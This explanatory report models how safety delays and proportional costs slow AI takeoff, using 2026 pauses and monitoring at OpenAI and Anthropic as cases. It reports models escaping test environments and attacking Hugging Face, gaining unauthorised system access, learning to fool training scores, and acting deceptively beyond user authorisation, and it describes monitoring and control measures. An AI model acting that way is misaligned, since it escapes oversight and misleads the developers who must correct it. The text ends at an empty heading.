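# Proportional safety costs and fixed delays in models of AI takeoff

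## How takeoff models turn research into AI progress

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human abilities to far exceeding them. How long it would last depends heavily on whether AI systems take over AI research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers have since turned this idea into equations, many borrowed from the economics of growth.

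The same equations can show how much safety work delays AI progress. A developer loses some progress if it halts for three months to examine a model, or if it permanently assigns a fifth of its researchers to safety. When AI progress speeds up further research, either loss may grow or shrink over time. The permanent assignment slows every step of this compounding process, but whether it sets the developer back more than the single halt when the feedback is strong depends on how research turns into progress.

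### The feedback loop

Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software, which in turn makes AI better. "Software" here covers every source of AI progress other than more computing power: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the tools and prompts people build around a model. Many takeoff models hold computing power ("compute") constant, partly because new chips take time to make and partly to see whether software progress alone could sustain the loop.

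*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, contains a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

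If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

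### The law of motion

Fuller models replace the papers with a continuous equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A stand for the software level, meaning how efficiently AI software turns compute into capability; doubling A does the work of doubling the compute. The rate at which A rises, written Ȧ, depends on the research input R and on the level already reached:

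Ȧ = a · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant a sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes duplicated effort, which Ord (2026) calls the stepping-on-toes effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling the amount of research done at once usually less than doubles the speed. With λ = 0.6, doubling R multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

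The exponent β describes ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate Ȧ/A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), so for a given research input, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. At β = 0.25, the growth rate falls by 16 per cent per doubling. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives examples of easy, one-time gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

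What goes into R? Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, builds it from cognitive labour L and compute for experiments C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

Here α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. At α = 0.5, the value that Davidson and Houlden use, doubling the labour without adding compute raises R by about 41 per cent. If α were 1, experiments would not affect R, and if it were close to 0, extra researchers would add little without more compute.

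This form assumes that labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, and that the diminishing returns never get steeper. If labour and experiments depend on each other more tightly than that, the benefit of extra labour shrinks as labour becomes abundant, and a constant α overstates the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. They don't commit to a particular function because they think nobody understands well enough how AI and human researchers differ or what extra intelligence is worth in research.

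The last step closes the loop. Once AI does the research, labour is proportional to the software level:

L = d · A

with d a constant. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Improvements that make AI smarter, as opposed to cheaper to run, have to enter through a conversion, and Forethought counts a capability gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

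This conversion could overstate or understate AI progress. Tadepalli points out that in models of this kind, some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems implausible, and if numbers are a poor substitute for ability, the real loop is weaker than the equation implies. Ord regards a model in which A measures only efficiency as something of a lower bound, because it leaves out research that makes AI more intelligent.

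Putting L and R into the law of motion leaves an equation with only one moving part:

Ȧ = k · A^(1 + λα − β)

The constant k absorbs a, d and the fixed compute.

### Two exponents that share a letter

It helps to name the combinations that appear in this equation. The parallel-labour exponent is p = λα, and doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, p is 0.3, so thirty times as many researchers make progress about 2.8 times faster. (Making each researcher think thirty times faster helps more. Forethought puts the gain at a factor of 5.5, or 30^0.5, because λ penalises only work that people or machines do side by side.)

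The returns to research, r = p/β, are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cognitive research labour. In the toy model where papers triple, r is about 0.63, and in the one where they grow by half, it is about 1.7.

The feedback exponent is φ = 1 + p − β, the power of A to which the rate of progress is proportional once AI does the research. The conversion between them is

φ − 1 = p − β = p(1 − 1/r)

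so φ is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. For Davidson and Houlden's median values, with β at 0.25, p is 0.3, r is 1.2 and φ is 1.05.

The literature uses r for both quantities. Forethought uses it for the returns to research, while Ord uses it for the exponent on A, which is φ in this report. Putting Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 into Ord's equation would give a much stronger explosion, with each doubling taking 87 per cent as long as the last instead of the correct 97 per cent. The mistake is easy to miss because both versions of r cross 1 at the same point.

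Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study the same law without a compute term, so p equals λ. For illustration they take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work. Because β is almost exactly 1, r and φ both come out at about 1.39, which hides the difference between them. Their r is not far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, yet φ − 1, which governs how quickly growth speeds up, is nearly eight times as large. Comparing papers therefore requires p or β as well as r.

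| Source | Feedback exponent (φ) | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | no separate symbol | r, with the subscript "cog" |
| Ord | r | no separate symbol |
| Li and colleagues | 1 + ε | r |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A | a product of three elasticities |
| Tadepalli | 1 + β(r* − 1), in the long run | r* |

### Doubling times in the three regimes

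The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(p−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−p) times as long as the one before. If β is above p, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can compensate, so doublings take longer and growth is slower than exponential. If β equals p, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If β is below p, doublings get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Economists call the case where β equals p a knife-edge, because any small departure from it makes growth slower or faster than exponential.

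The table works this through for p = 0.3 and a first doubling of 30 days.

| r | φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All later doublings finished by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 104 days | 605 days | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 days | 300 days | never |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 22 days | 258 days | day 881 |
| 2.4 | 1.175 | 0.89 | 10 days | 185 days | day 263 |

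Over the first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, the case with r = 1.2 is hard to distinguish from plain exponential growth. Crossing the threshold changes the eventual shape of the curve but makes little difference to the dates at first. The size of that difference also depends on p. Forethought gives an illustration that leaves out duplicated effort and compute bottlenecks, which amounts to setting p at 1. In it, a first doubling of one month is followed by doublings of 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, which corresponds to r = 3. With the same r but p at 0.3, each doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the last instead of 63 per cent.

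Forethought suggests that people might hold progress close to a knife-edge, although an exact one looks like a mathematical curiosity. They could impose barriers when progress seemed alarmingly fast and remove them when it seemed slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

For calculations it is convenient to have the time needed to multiply software by some factor M. If g is the growth rate at the start, that time is

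t(M) = (1 − M^(1−φ)) / ((φ − 1) · g)

or ln(M)/g when φ is exactly 1. One practical trap is that "doubling time" can mean either ln(2)/g, the doubling time that the starting growth rate implies, or the time software really takes to double. When growth is accelerating the second is shorter. In the example that Li and colleagues work out, with φ = 1.39, a starting growth rate that implies 4.5 months gives a real first doubling of 3.94 months.

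### What the infinity means

When φ is above 1, t(M) stays below a finite limit however large M becomes, so the model passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called singular growth. In Li and colleagues' example, that date comes after 16.65 months.

Using such a model doesn't require believing that growth would actually become infinite. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population remains finite, as Li and colleagues observe, but the curve could still describe a long stretch of history fairly well before something the equation omitted took over. Ord treats the infinities in takeoff models the same way, as signs that some new factor must intervene before the predicted date. The model can still be good within the range where it is valid.

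One omitted factor may be a ceiling on software progress. Forethought estimates that once AI takes over the research, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches effective limits. In the simulations, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so an explosion that begins with r above 1 speeds up for a while, then slows and stops. The authors concede that returns could deteriorate much sooner, or hold up until very near the limit. The continuous equation also treats the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, as zero.

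Asking how soon a model reaches some large but finite level of capability is more useful than asking how soon it reaches infinity.

### Human-driven and AI-driven research

Everything since the step L = d · A applies only once AI does the research. For most of the history of AI, people did it, and L grew because companies hired more researchers, a cause outside the equation. If labour grows at a steady rate while compute for experiments stays fixed, the same law of motion implies that software's growth rate settles where extra labour just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. There, p times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software, so software grows r times as fast as labour.

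An r of 1.2 thus means steady exponential growth in the human-driven phase and accelerating growth in the AI-driven phase. If hiring stopped in the human-driven phase, growth would slow whatever the value of r, because β is positive and research effort would no longer grow. Researchers can use the link between the two growth rates to estimate r from past data, before AI has taken over the research. Experiment compute has also been growing, which complicates the estimate.

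Cunningham and colleagues describe the change between the phases as the addition of a second feedback loop. In the first loop, which is always present, existing technology affects how hard the next discovery is. The second loop starts when AI contributes to research, because better algorithms then make AI more capable, and more capable AI produces better algorithms. They call acceleration self-sustaining when the two loops together push the total elasticity above 1, so that the growth rate of software rises as software improves, even if outside inputs are held fixed. Their rough calculation puts the feedback below that threshold for now, but strengthening.

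In practice, a long period separates the phases. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues caution that this figure does not measure effective research labour. An agent can run all day on work that adds little, or finish quickly and leave people with a decision that takes a week.

Tadepalli models the period before full automation, when AI performs a growing share of research tasks and the share left to people shrinks but never reaches zero. Because the tasks complement one another, efficiency gains alone eventually leave research limited by the human tasks, and capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks. Each kind of gain has its own return to research. With human staff and compute fixed, an explosion requires the smaller return, r*, to exceed 1. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself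 without full automation, provided that AI keeps taking over human tasks fast enough.

### Adding the cost of safety

Davidson and Houlden start their simulations in the AI-driven phase, which Forethought describes as a scenario where no human bottlenecks slow progress. Nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have developed, make sure the work is safe, or assess legal risk. This assumption is reasonable for estimating how fast the loop could run, but it leaves open how the trajectory would change if a developer took those steps. It also leaves open the effect of the restrictions Ord lists that companies or governments might adopt, including careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and enforced pauses at particular capability levels.

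To answer that, each measure needs a place in the equations. Many of them act through the speed factor m, which is research speed with the safety cost divided by research speed without it; m = 0.8 means that progress is 20 per cent slower. The costs fall into four kinds:

- A one-off delay, D, is a single period in which progress stops and after which it resumes as before.
- A constant proportional cost multiplies research speed by the same m at every capability level.
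- A rising cost is a proportional cost whose bite grows as AI becomes more capable, so that m falls as A rises.
- A per-generation delay adds a fixed period to every cycle in which one AI system helps to produce the next.

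## Deciding what kind of cost a safety measure imposes

Developers announce pauses, new reviews and changes of staff, not values of D or m. To put one of these measures into a model, it helps to ask four questions in order:

1. Does the cost recur?
2. If so, does it recur with the calendar, with each unit of research, or with each new model?
3. Does it grow as AI becomes more capable?
4. Which input does it take: researchers, AI labour, compute for experiments, or elapsed time?

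A safety cost that does not recur is a fixed delay, however long it lasts. A company that stops training for a month to rebuild its security loses that month once. If the rebuilt security also slows every later experiment, the same measure imposes a proportional cost too, and the model has to include both.

A safety measure that recurs with the calendar takes a fixed share of the time. For example, a rule that nobody does research on one day in five gives m = 0.8, provided the work doesn't move to the other four days. A measure that recurs with each unit of research also gives a constant m. Monitoring works this way, because twice as many AI agents need twice as much of it, so its share stays the same. A ten-day check before each new model is a per-generation delay, because it lasts ten days whether the previous model took a year to build or a month.

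Whether a safety measure's cost grows with capability depends on the share of resources it uses, not the amount. Monitoring whose compute use doubles whenever research compute doubles is a constant proportional cost. If monitoring goes from using a tenth of research compute to a quarter as models improve, it is a rising cost.

### The "alignment tax"

Researchers have long grouped these costs together as the "alignment tax". Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, helped spread the term with his 2019 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*. He used it to mean the extra cost of insisting on a system that does what its developers intend, and he distinguished work that reduces this cost from work that gets developers to accept it.

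In 2022 OpenAI researchers used "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean the drop in GPT-3's scores on some standard language tests after they trained it to follow instructions. Lower scores make a product worse, but converting them into a speed factor also requires knowing how much less research the weaker model can do.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety Tax Functions* (2024) treats the safety tax as a function of capability instead of a single number. In the notation used here, m then depends on A. If the proportional cost is constant, m stays constant, and if the cost rises with capability, m falls as A rises. The value of m could also dip over one dangerous range of capability and recover afterwards, for instance if developers need heavy monitoring at first and later find a less demanding way to verify what a model is doing.

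### From a share of inputs to a share of speed

Suppose a developer moves a share s of its cognitive labour and a share u of its experiment compute to safety work. Research keeps (1 − s)L and (1 − u)C. Putting these into R = L^α · C^(1−α), raising the result to the power λ and dividing by the speed without the cost leaves

m = (1 − s)^(λα) × (1 − u)^(λ(1−α))

The software level cancels because the two speeds are compared at the same A. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, both exponents are 0.3. Lost time slows progress in direct proportion, so if all research stops for a fifth of the time, progress is a fifth slower.

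| Share given up | Slowdown if it is labour | Slowdown if it is labour and compute | Slowdown if it is elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 34.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 49.9% | 74.9% | 90% |

Losing a fifth of cognitive labour therefore slows progress by only about 6.5 per cent, because the remaining researchers duplicate less of one another's work and each have more compute. Assuming that progress slows by a fifth as well would overstate the slowdown threefold. To slow progress by 20 per cent through labour alone, the developer would have to give up 52 per cent of its cognitive labour.

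The formula assumes that the measure removes some workers and leaves the rest as fast as before. A safeguard that makes every AI researcher 20 per cent slower reduces progress more than one that removes 20 per cent of them, because λ does not apply to individual speed. Progress is then multiplied by 0.8^0.5, a slowdown of 10.6 per cent. The effect also depends on the balance between labour and compute. If α were 0.2, losing a fifth of the compute would slow progress by 10.2 per cent, and losing a fifth of the labour would slow it by 2.6 per cent.

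L includes both human researchers and AI labour, so a share of the staff is not always the same share of L. If AI agents supplied three-quarters of the effective labour, moving a fifth of the human researchers would remove 5 per cent of L and slow progress by 1.5 per cent. The effect would be different if only people could do some of the work.

How much a percentage pledge slows progress depends on what the percentage is measured against. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured up to that date, over four years, to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge did not cover compute bought later, so if OpenAI's total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2 per cent of the new total. Taking all of it from experiments would then have slowed progress by 0.6 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left.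 Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the compute.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. RL is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI used the time to test and harden its research environments and to extend its monitoring.

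This is a one-off delay, but D is probably less than 14 days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), only some aspects of training stopped, while smaller training runs, other research and product work went on. A partial pause that lowers research speed to a fraction m of normal for T days delays progress by about (1 − m) · T days. If OpenAI had left half of its experiment compute idle for the two weeks and kept all its labour at work, m would have been 0.81 and the delay 2.6 days. OpenAI did not publish the share of its research that stopped, and it could have put some of the idle chips to other uses.

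The figure may need to be larger if every new model has to go through a large RL run, because pausing that run could delay the next generation by the full two weeks, whatever else the researchers are doing. The law of motion can't represent such a bottleneck because it treats progress as continuous. A modeller who thinks the paused run was a bottleneck should enter the full two weeks as a delay to that generation.

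OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI didn't say when the hold began. The run was already on hold on 18 August, so the delay lasted at least ten days, and could have lasted well over a month if it began soon after the July attack. This too is a one-off delay to part of the research.

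A broader halt followed in September, after a model exploited a misconfiguration and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that RL training and internal inference (running trained models) resumed on 1 October, so the halt took AI labour from OpenAI's own researchers as well as training time. Its length is uncertain because the sources disagree about when the incident happened. Singh dates it to 2 September, whereas InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), in the Greek technology press, dates it to 20 September and says training was suspended for the rest of the month. The later date would make the halt no longer than 11 days.

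When training resumed, OpenAI no longer gave its frontier models access to the live internet and instead built them a large archive of stored web pages. The halt was a one-off delay, but the isolation is a continuing cost whose size is unknown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by InfoCom, had argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI's archive may impose a much smaller cost.

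### Staff moves and frozen training at Anthropic

Anthropic's measures are harder to sort because several overlapped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An RL environment is a set of tasks on which a model practises, together with the means of scoring it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed shut until they could be reviewed by hand. Anthropic did not publish the pause's exact length or the share of training affected, so the pause is a one-off delay with an unknown D.

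Two earlier events are easier to measure. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, one of its models, after it saw signs that the model was learning to fool the scoring. This set the run back by about three days. From April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems. Existing environments could stay in use during the freeze, so training did not stop for a month, and a modeller who entered D = 30 would be wrongly assuming that all research had stopped.

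Anthropic also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The move involved a lot of labour, but product engineers mostly build features for customers, and that work enters neither L nor C. The move meant fewer new products and perhaps less revenue.

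A takeoff model requires the number of researchers who left pretraining or RL for safeguards and security at the same time. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.) Anthropic says that some researchers moved, but not how many. If they had made up a tenth of its research labour and stayed away for three months, the company would have lost about three days of progress.

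In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a longer delay. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Axios also covered the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

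So far this is a one-off delay with a published minimum length, and it holds up a step that the next generation cannot skip. Anthropic delayed the run because it wanted a higher standard for the next generation than it had yet reached. If each later generation requires a still higher standard, and another six weeks to reach it, the delay will recur with every generation. One instance is not enough to tell whether that will happen.

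Outsiders also cannot check the six-week figure because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date. Its author still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, about a delay of "more than a month".

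Withholding a finished model from customers does not necessarily slow research. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. The Wall Street Journal, quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also reported that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL. The feedback loop depends on what OpenAI's researchers can use, so a cancelled release belongs in the equations only if it also deprives them of a model or if the lost revenue later reduces their compute.

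### Monitoring

As a standing safety measure, OpenAI now runs detectors on its models' internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute that it monitors, with large differences between workloads.

Monitoring slows research proportionally because its overhead recurs with each unit of research, but the slowdown is less than 20 per cent. With a fixed supply of chips, every 100 units of compute used for monitored work require 20 more for the monitor, so useful work falls to 100/120, or 83 per cent, of its unmonitored level. If OpenAI monitored all its AI labour and none of its experiments, m would be (1/1.2)^0.3, a slowdown of 5.3 per cent. If the same overhead applied to all experiment compute as well, the slowdown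 would be 10.4 per cent. This second figure is too high for a company that also uses experiment compute for things other than inference. OpenAI does not say what share of its research compute it monitors, and nobody can calculate m without it.

Whether the cost is constant or rising depends partly on coverage, which raises the cost as it widens but only until it is complete. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. After it concluded that the more capable Astra might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

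The evidence is mixed on the other trend, the overhead on each unit of monitored work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If more cases have to go to the expensive investigators, the 20 per cent will grow. But OpenAI also expects its models to do most security work soon, which it thinks will let the safeguards scale with capability. A constant m of about 0.95 is a reasonable starting assumption for monitoring AI labour, with a rising overhead as the alternative to test.

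Safety measures can take elapsed time and human attention as well as compute. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI has also described a monitor for long-running models that can stop a session until the user has examined it. These stops might take little time and attention overall if false alarms are rare, but OpenAI has not published how often they interrupt legitimate research.

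In the spring, Anthropic had trouble with the human part of its checks on RL environments. It was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every one that the automated review flagged. The cost per environment may have been constant, but the number of environments was growing faster than the capacity to judge them. When that happens, either the checks get worse or research waits for them, which is a rising cost.

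### Checks before the next step

In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. It acknowledged that such requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but did not say by how many days.

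The kind of cost depends on how OpenAI carries out the requirement. If a run has to stop while people write and review the case, the requirement is a per-generation delay. If a team prepares the case while the run continues, it takes a share of labour without changing the schedule. If a developer had to renew the case many times within a run, the cost would be proportional to the amount of research. The cost could also rise over time, since OpenAI expects each new level of capability to bring new complexity that makes rigorous cases harder to produce.

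For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. This evaluation directly affects the feedback loop because it determines when most of the company's researchers can start using the new model. Until then they still have the old one, so this kind of delay postpones the gain in AI labour from a new generation without stopping research.

Anthropic has a similar rule. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to help build more capable successors. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment, and he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Both waits are per-generation delays. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, and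 a generous reading of the exemption would shorten the effective delay.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, propose that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. They favour defining the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. If each generation crosses one threshold, this works like a per-generation delay. But a developer that released many small improvements between thresholds would face fewer checks than it released models, and a large jump might cross several thresholds at once. Perplexity is also a rather imperfect measure. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

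All these checks raise the question of what happens when an AI model fails them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing AI development means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than imposing a fixed delay. The length of the delay then depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. A takeoff model can represent this delay with a range of values, including some that grow from one generation of AI to the next.

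### An extra year or two

Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave a much larger figure, "an extra year or two". The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes his proposal as a three-step framework to slow AI development and allow more time to manage its risks. The year or two is the time to be gained, and several kinds of cost could produce it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by its result, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed.

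A complete halt of one year would extend a two-year stretch of progress to three years. Four to six waits of 60 to 90 days would do the same if research stopped during each. A constant proportional cost would need m = 2/3 to add the same year. Reaching that value by reassigning labour alone would require 74 per cent of all cognitive labour at p = 0.3. Equal cuts to labour and experiment compute would still have to remove about half of each.

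## A single delay and a constant proportional cost

A halt of one year and a speed factor of 2/3 delay a milestone equally only if it is two years away. If it is ten years away, the halt still costs one year, but the speed factor costs five. This contrast follows from a single assumption, that the rate of progress depends only on the current software level:

Ȧ = f(A)

### A shift and a stretch

Let A(t) be the software level at time t without any safety cost. To find how long the climb to a milestone A′ takes, Ord adds up the time for each small gain, which is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level:

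T = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level up to A′

A halt of length D adds D to this total and delays every later milestone by D, so A(t) becomes A(t − D) after the halt. A constant proportional cost replaces f(A) with m · f(A), so each small gain takes 1/m times as long. The total becomes T/m, and A(t) becomes A(mt). This satisfies the modified growth law because the derivative of A(mt) is m · Ȧ(mt), which equals m · f(A(mt)).

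On a graph, the halt shifts the later part of the curve to the right, and the constant cost stretches the curve horizontally. In Ȧ = k · A^φ, the halt leaves the equation unchanged once research resumes, and the constant cost only replaces k with mk. Neither changes the feedback exponent φ, so growth that was exponential or singular before remains so.

The proof doesn't require f to be a power of A, so it also covers Forethought's simulations, in which returns fall as software nears a ceiling. It also covers a case Ord describes, in which Ȧ is proportional to A · log(A) and A grows faster than exponentially but doesn't become infinite in finite time. The proof fails if m changes with the software level, if progress depends on the date as well as on A, or if one model has to be finished before work on the next can begin.

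A single delay adds all of the extra time at one capability level, and researchers then pass through the later levels as quickly as they would have anyway, whereas a constant proportional cost lengthens the time spent at every level by the same percentage.

### The break-even delay

The two costs delay a milestone equally when T + D = T/m, which gives

D = T(1/m − 1)

T is the time it would have taken to reach the milestone without the cost, counted from when the cost began, not from the start of the takeoff. The table gives D in months.

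| Speed factor (m) | Milestone 6 months away | 12 months away | 24 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Rearranged, the formula gives T = D · m/(1 − m), the time to a milestone at which a proportional slowdown and a halt of length D cause the same delay. At m = 0.8 this is four times the length of the halt, and at m = 0.95 it is nineteen times. A complete stop of six weeks, the minimum that Anthropic announced for its next pretraining run, would therefore delay any milestone less than 26 months away by more than a constant 5 per cent slowdown would.

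If a developer drops a proportional cost after S months, it is left with a fixed delay of (1 − m)S months. While the cost applies, the developer falls behind the schedule it would otherwise have kept, at a rate that doesn't depend on the returns to research. With m = 0.8, it falls behind by six days in every thirty. The returns to research determine how long this lag builds up before the developer reaches the milestone.

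### The lag under weak and strong feedback

The next table applies m = 0.8 to the AI-driven phase and keeps the assumptions of the earlier table of doubling times: p = 0.3, a first doubling that takes 30 days without the cost, and fixed compute.

| r | Lag after 10 doublings | Lag after 30 doublings | Largest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 151 days | 3,178 days | no limit |
| 1.0 | 75 days | 225 days | no limit |
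| 1.2 | 64 days | 142 days | 220 days |
| 2.4 | 46 days | 64 days | 66 days |

When r is 1 or less, the time the baseline takes to reach a milestone grows without limit as the milestones get higher. The lag is always a quarter of that time, so it eventually exceeds any fixed delay. A developer with r = 0.6 that kept the 20 per cent slowdown for 30 doublings would finish almost nine years late.

When r is above 1, the model without the cost passes every finite level before some date t*. No milestone can take longer than t*, so the lag can never exceed

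t*(1/m − 1)

With twelve months left, m = 0.8 adds at most three months, however high the milestone. With six months left, it adds at most six weeks. For the power law, t* equals 1/((φ − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate of software, so the same percentage cost adds fewer months when the feedback exponent φ or g is higher.

Stronger feedback makes the proportional cost matter less if delays are measured in time, m is constant and outside inputs are fixed. This runs against the claim that proportional costs matter more than fixed delays when feedback is strong. A 90-day halt adds 90 days in every row of the table. At r = 0.6, the 20 per cent slowdown adds more than that by the tenth doubling, but at r = 2.4 it adds less than 90 days, even by the singularity.

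The stretch result already includes the effect behind the opposite intuition, which is that a small loss of speed leaves less AI labour for the next improvement and so slows the one after that. At any given level of software, the developer has the same AI labour as it would have had without the cost, only later, and the next doubling takes 1/m times as long. The extra time is a fixed share of each doubling, so it shrinks as the doublings get shorter under strong feedback.

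A developer can still gain a lot of time by slowing down if it accepts a very low m. Adding a year when T months remain requires m = T/(T + 12). With a year left, m is 1/2, so research runs at half speed. At p = 0.3, this would require diverting about 90 per cent of all cognitive labour from research if nothing else changed. With six months left, m is 1/3 and the share diverted rises to 97 per cent.

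Proposals to slow AI by reallocating compute involve cuts of this size. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies limit the share of their compute that goes to AI capabilities research, and use the rest for customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative example, capabilities research starts with 64 per cent of a company's compute, so a 15 per cent cap would cut its compute by more than three quarters.

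If AI did all the research, the cut would fall equally on AI labour and experiments, and m would be about 0.42 at λ = 0.6. In the model used here, that delays the explosion by a year if it was otherwise just under nine months away, and by less if it was closer. The later a developer adopts such a cap, the less time the cap can add.

### When people do the research and inputs keep growing

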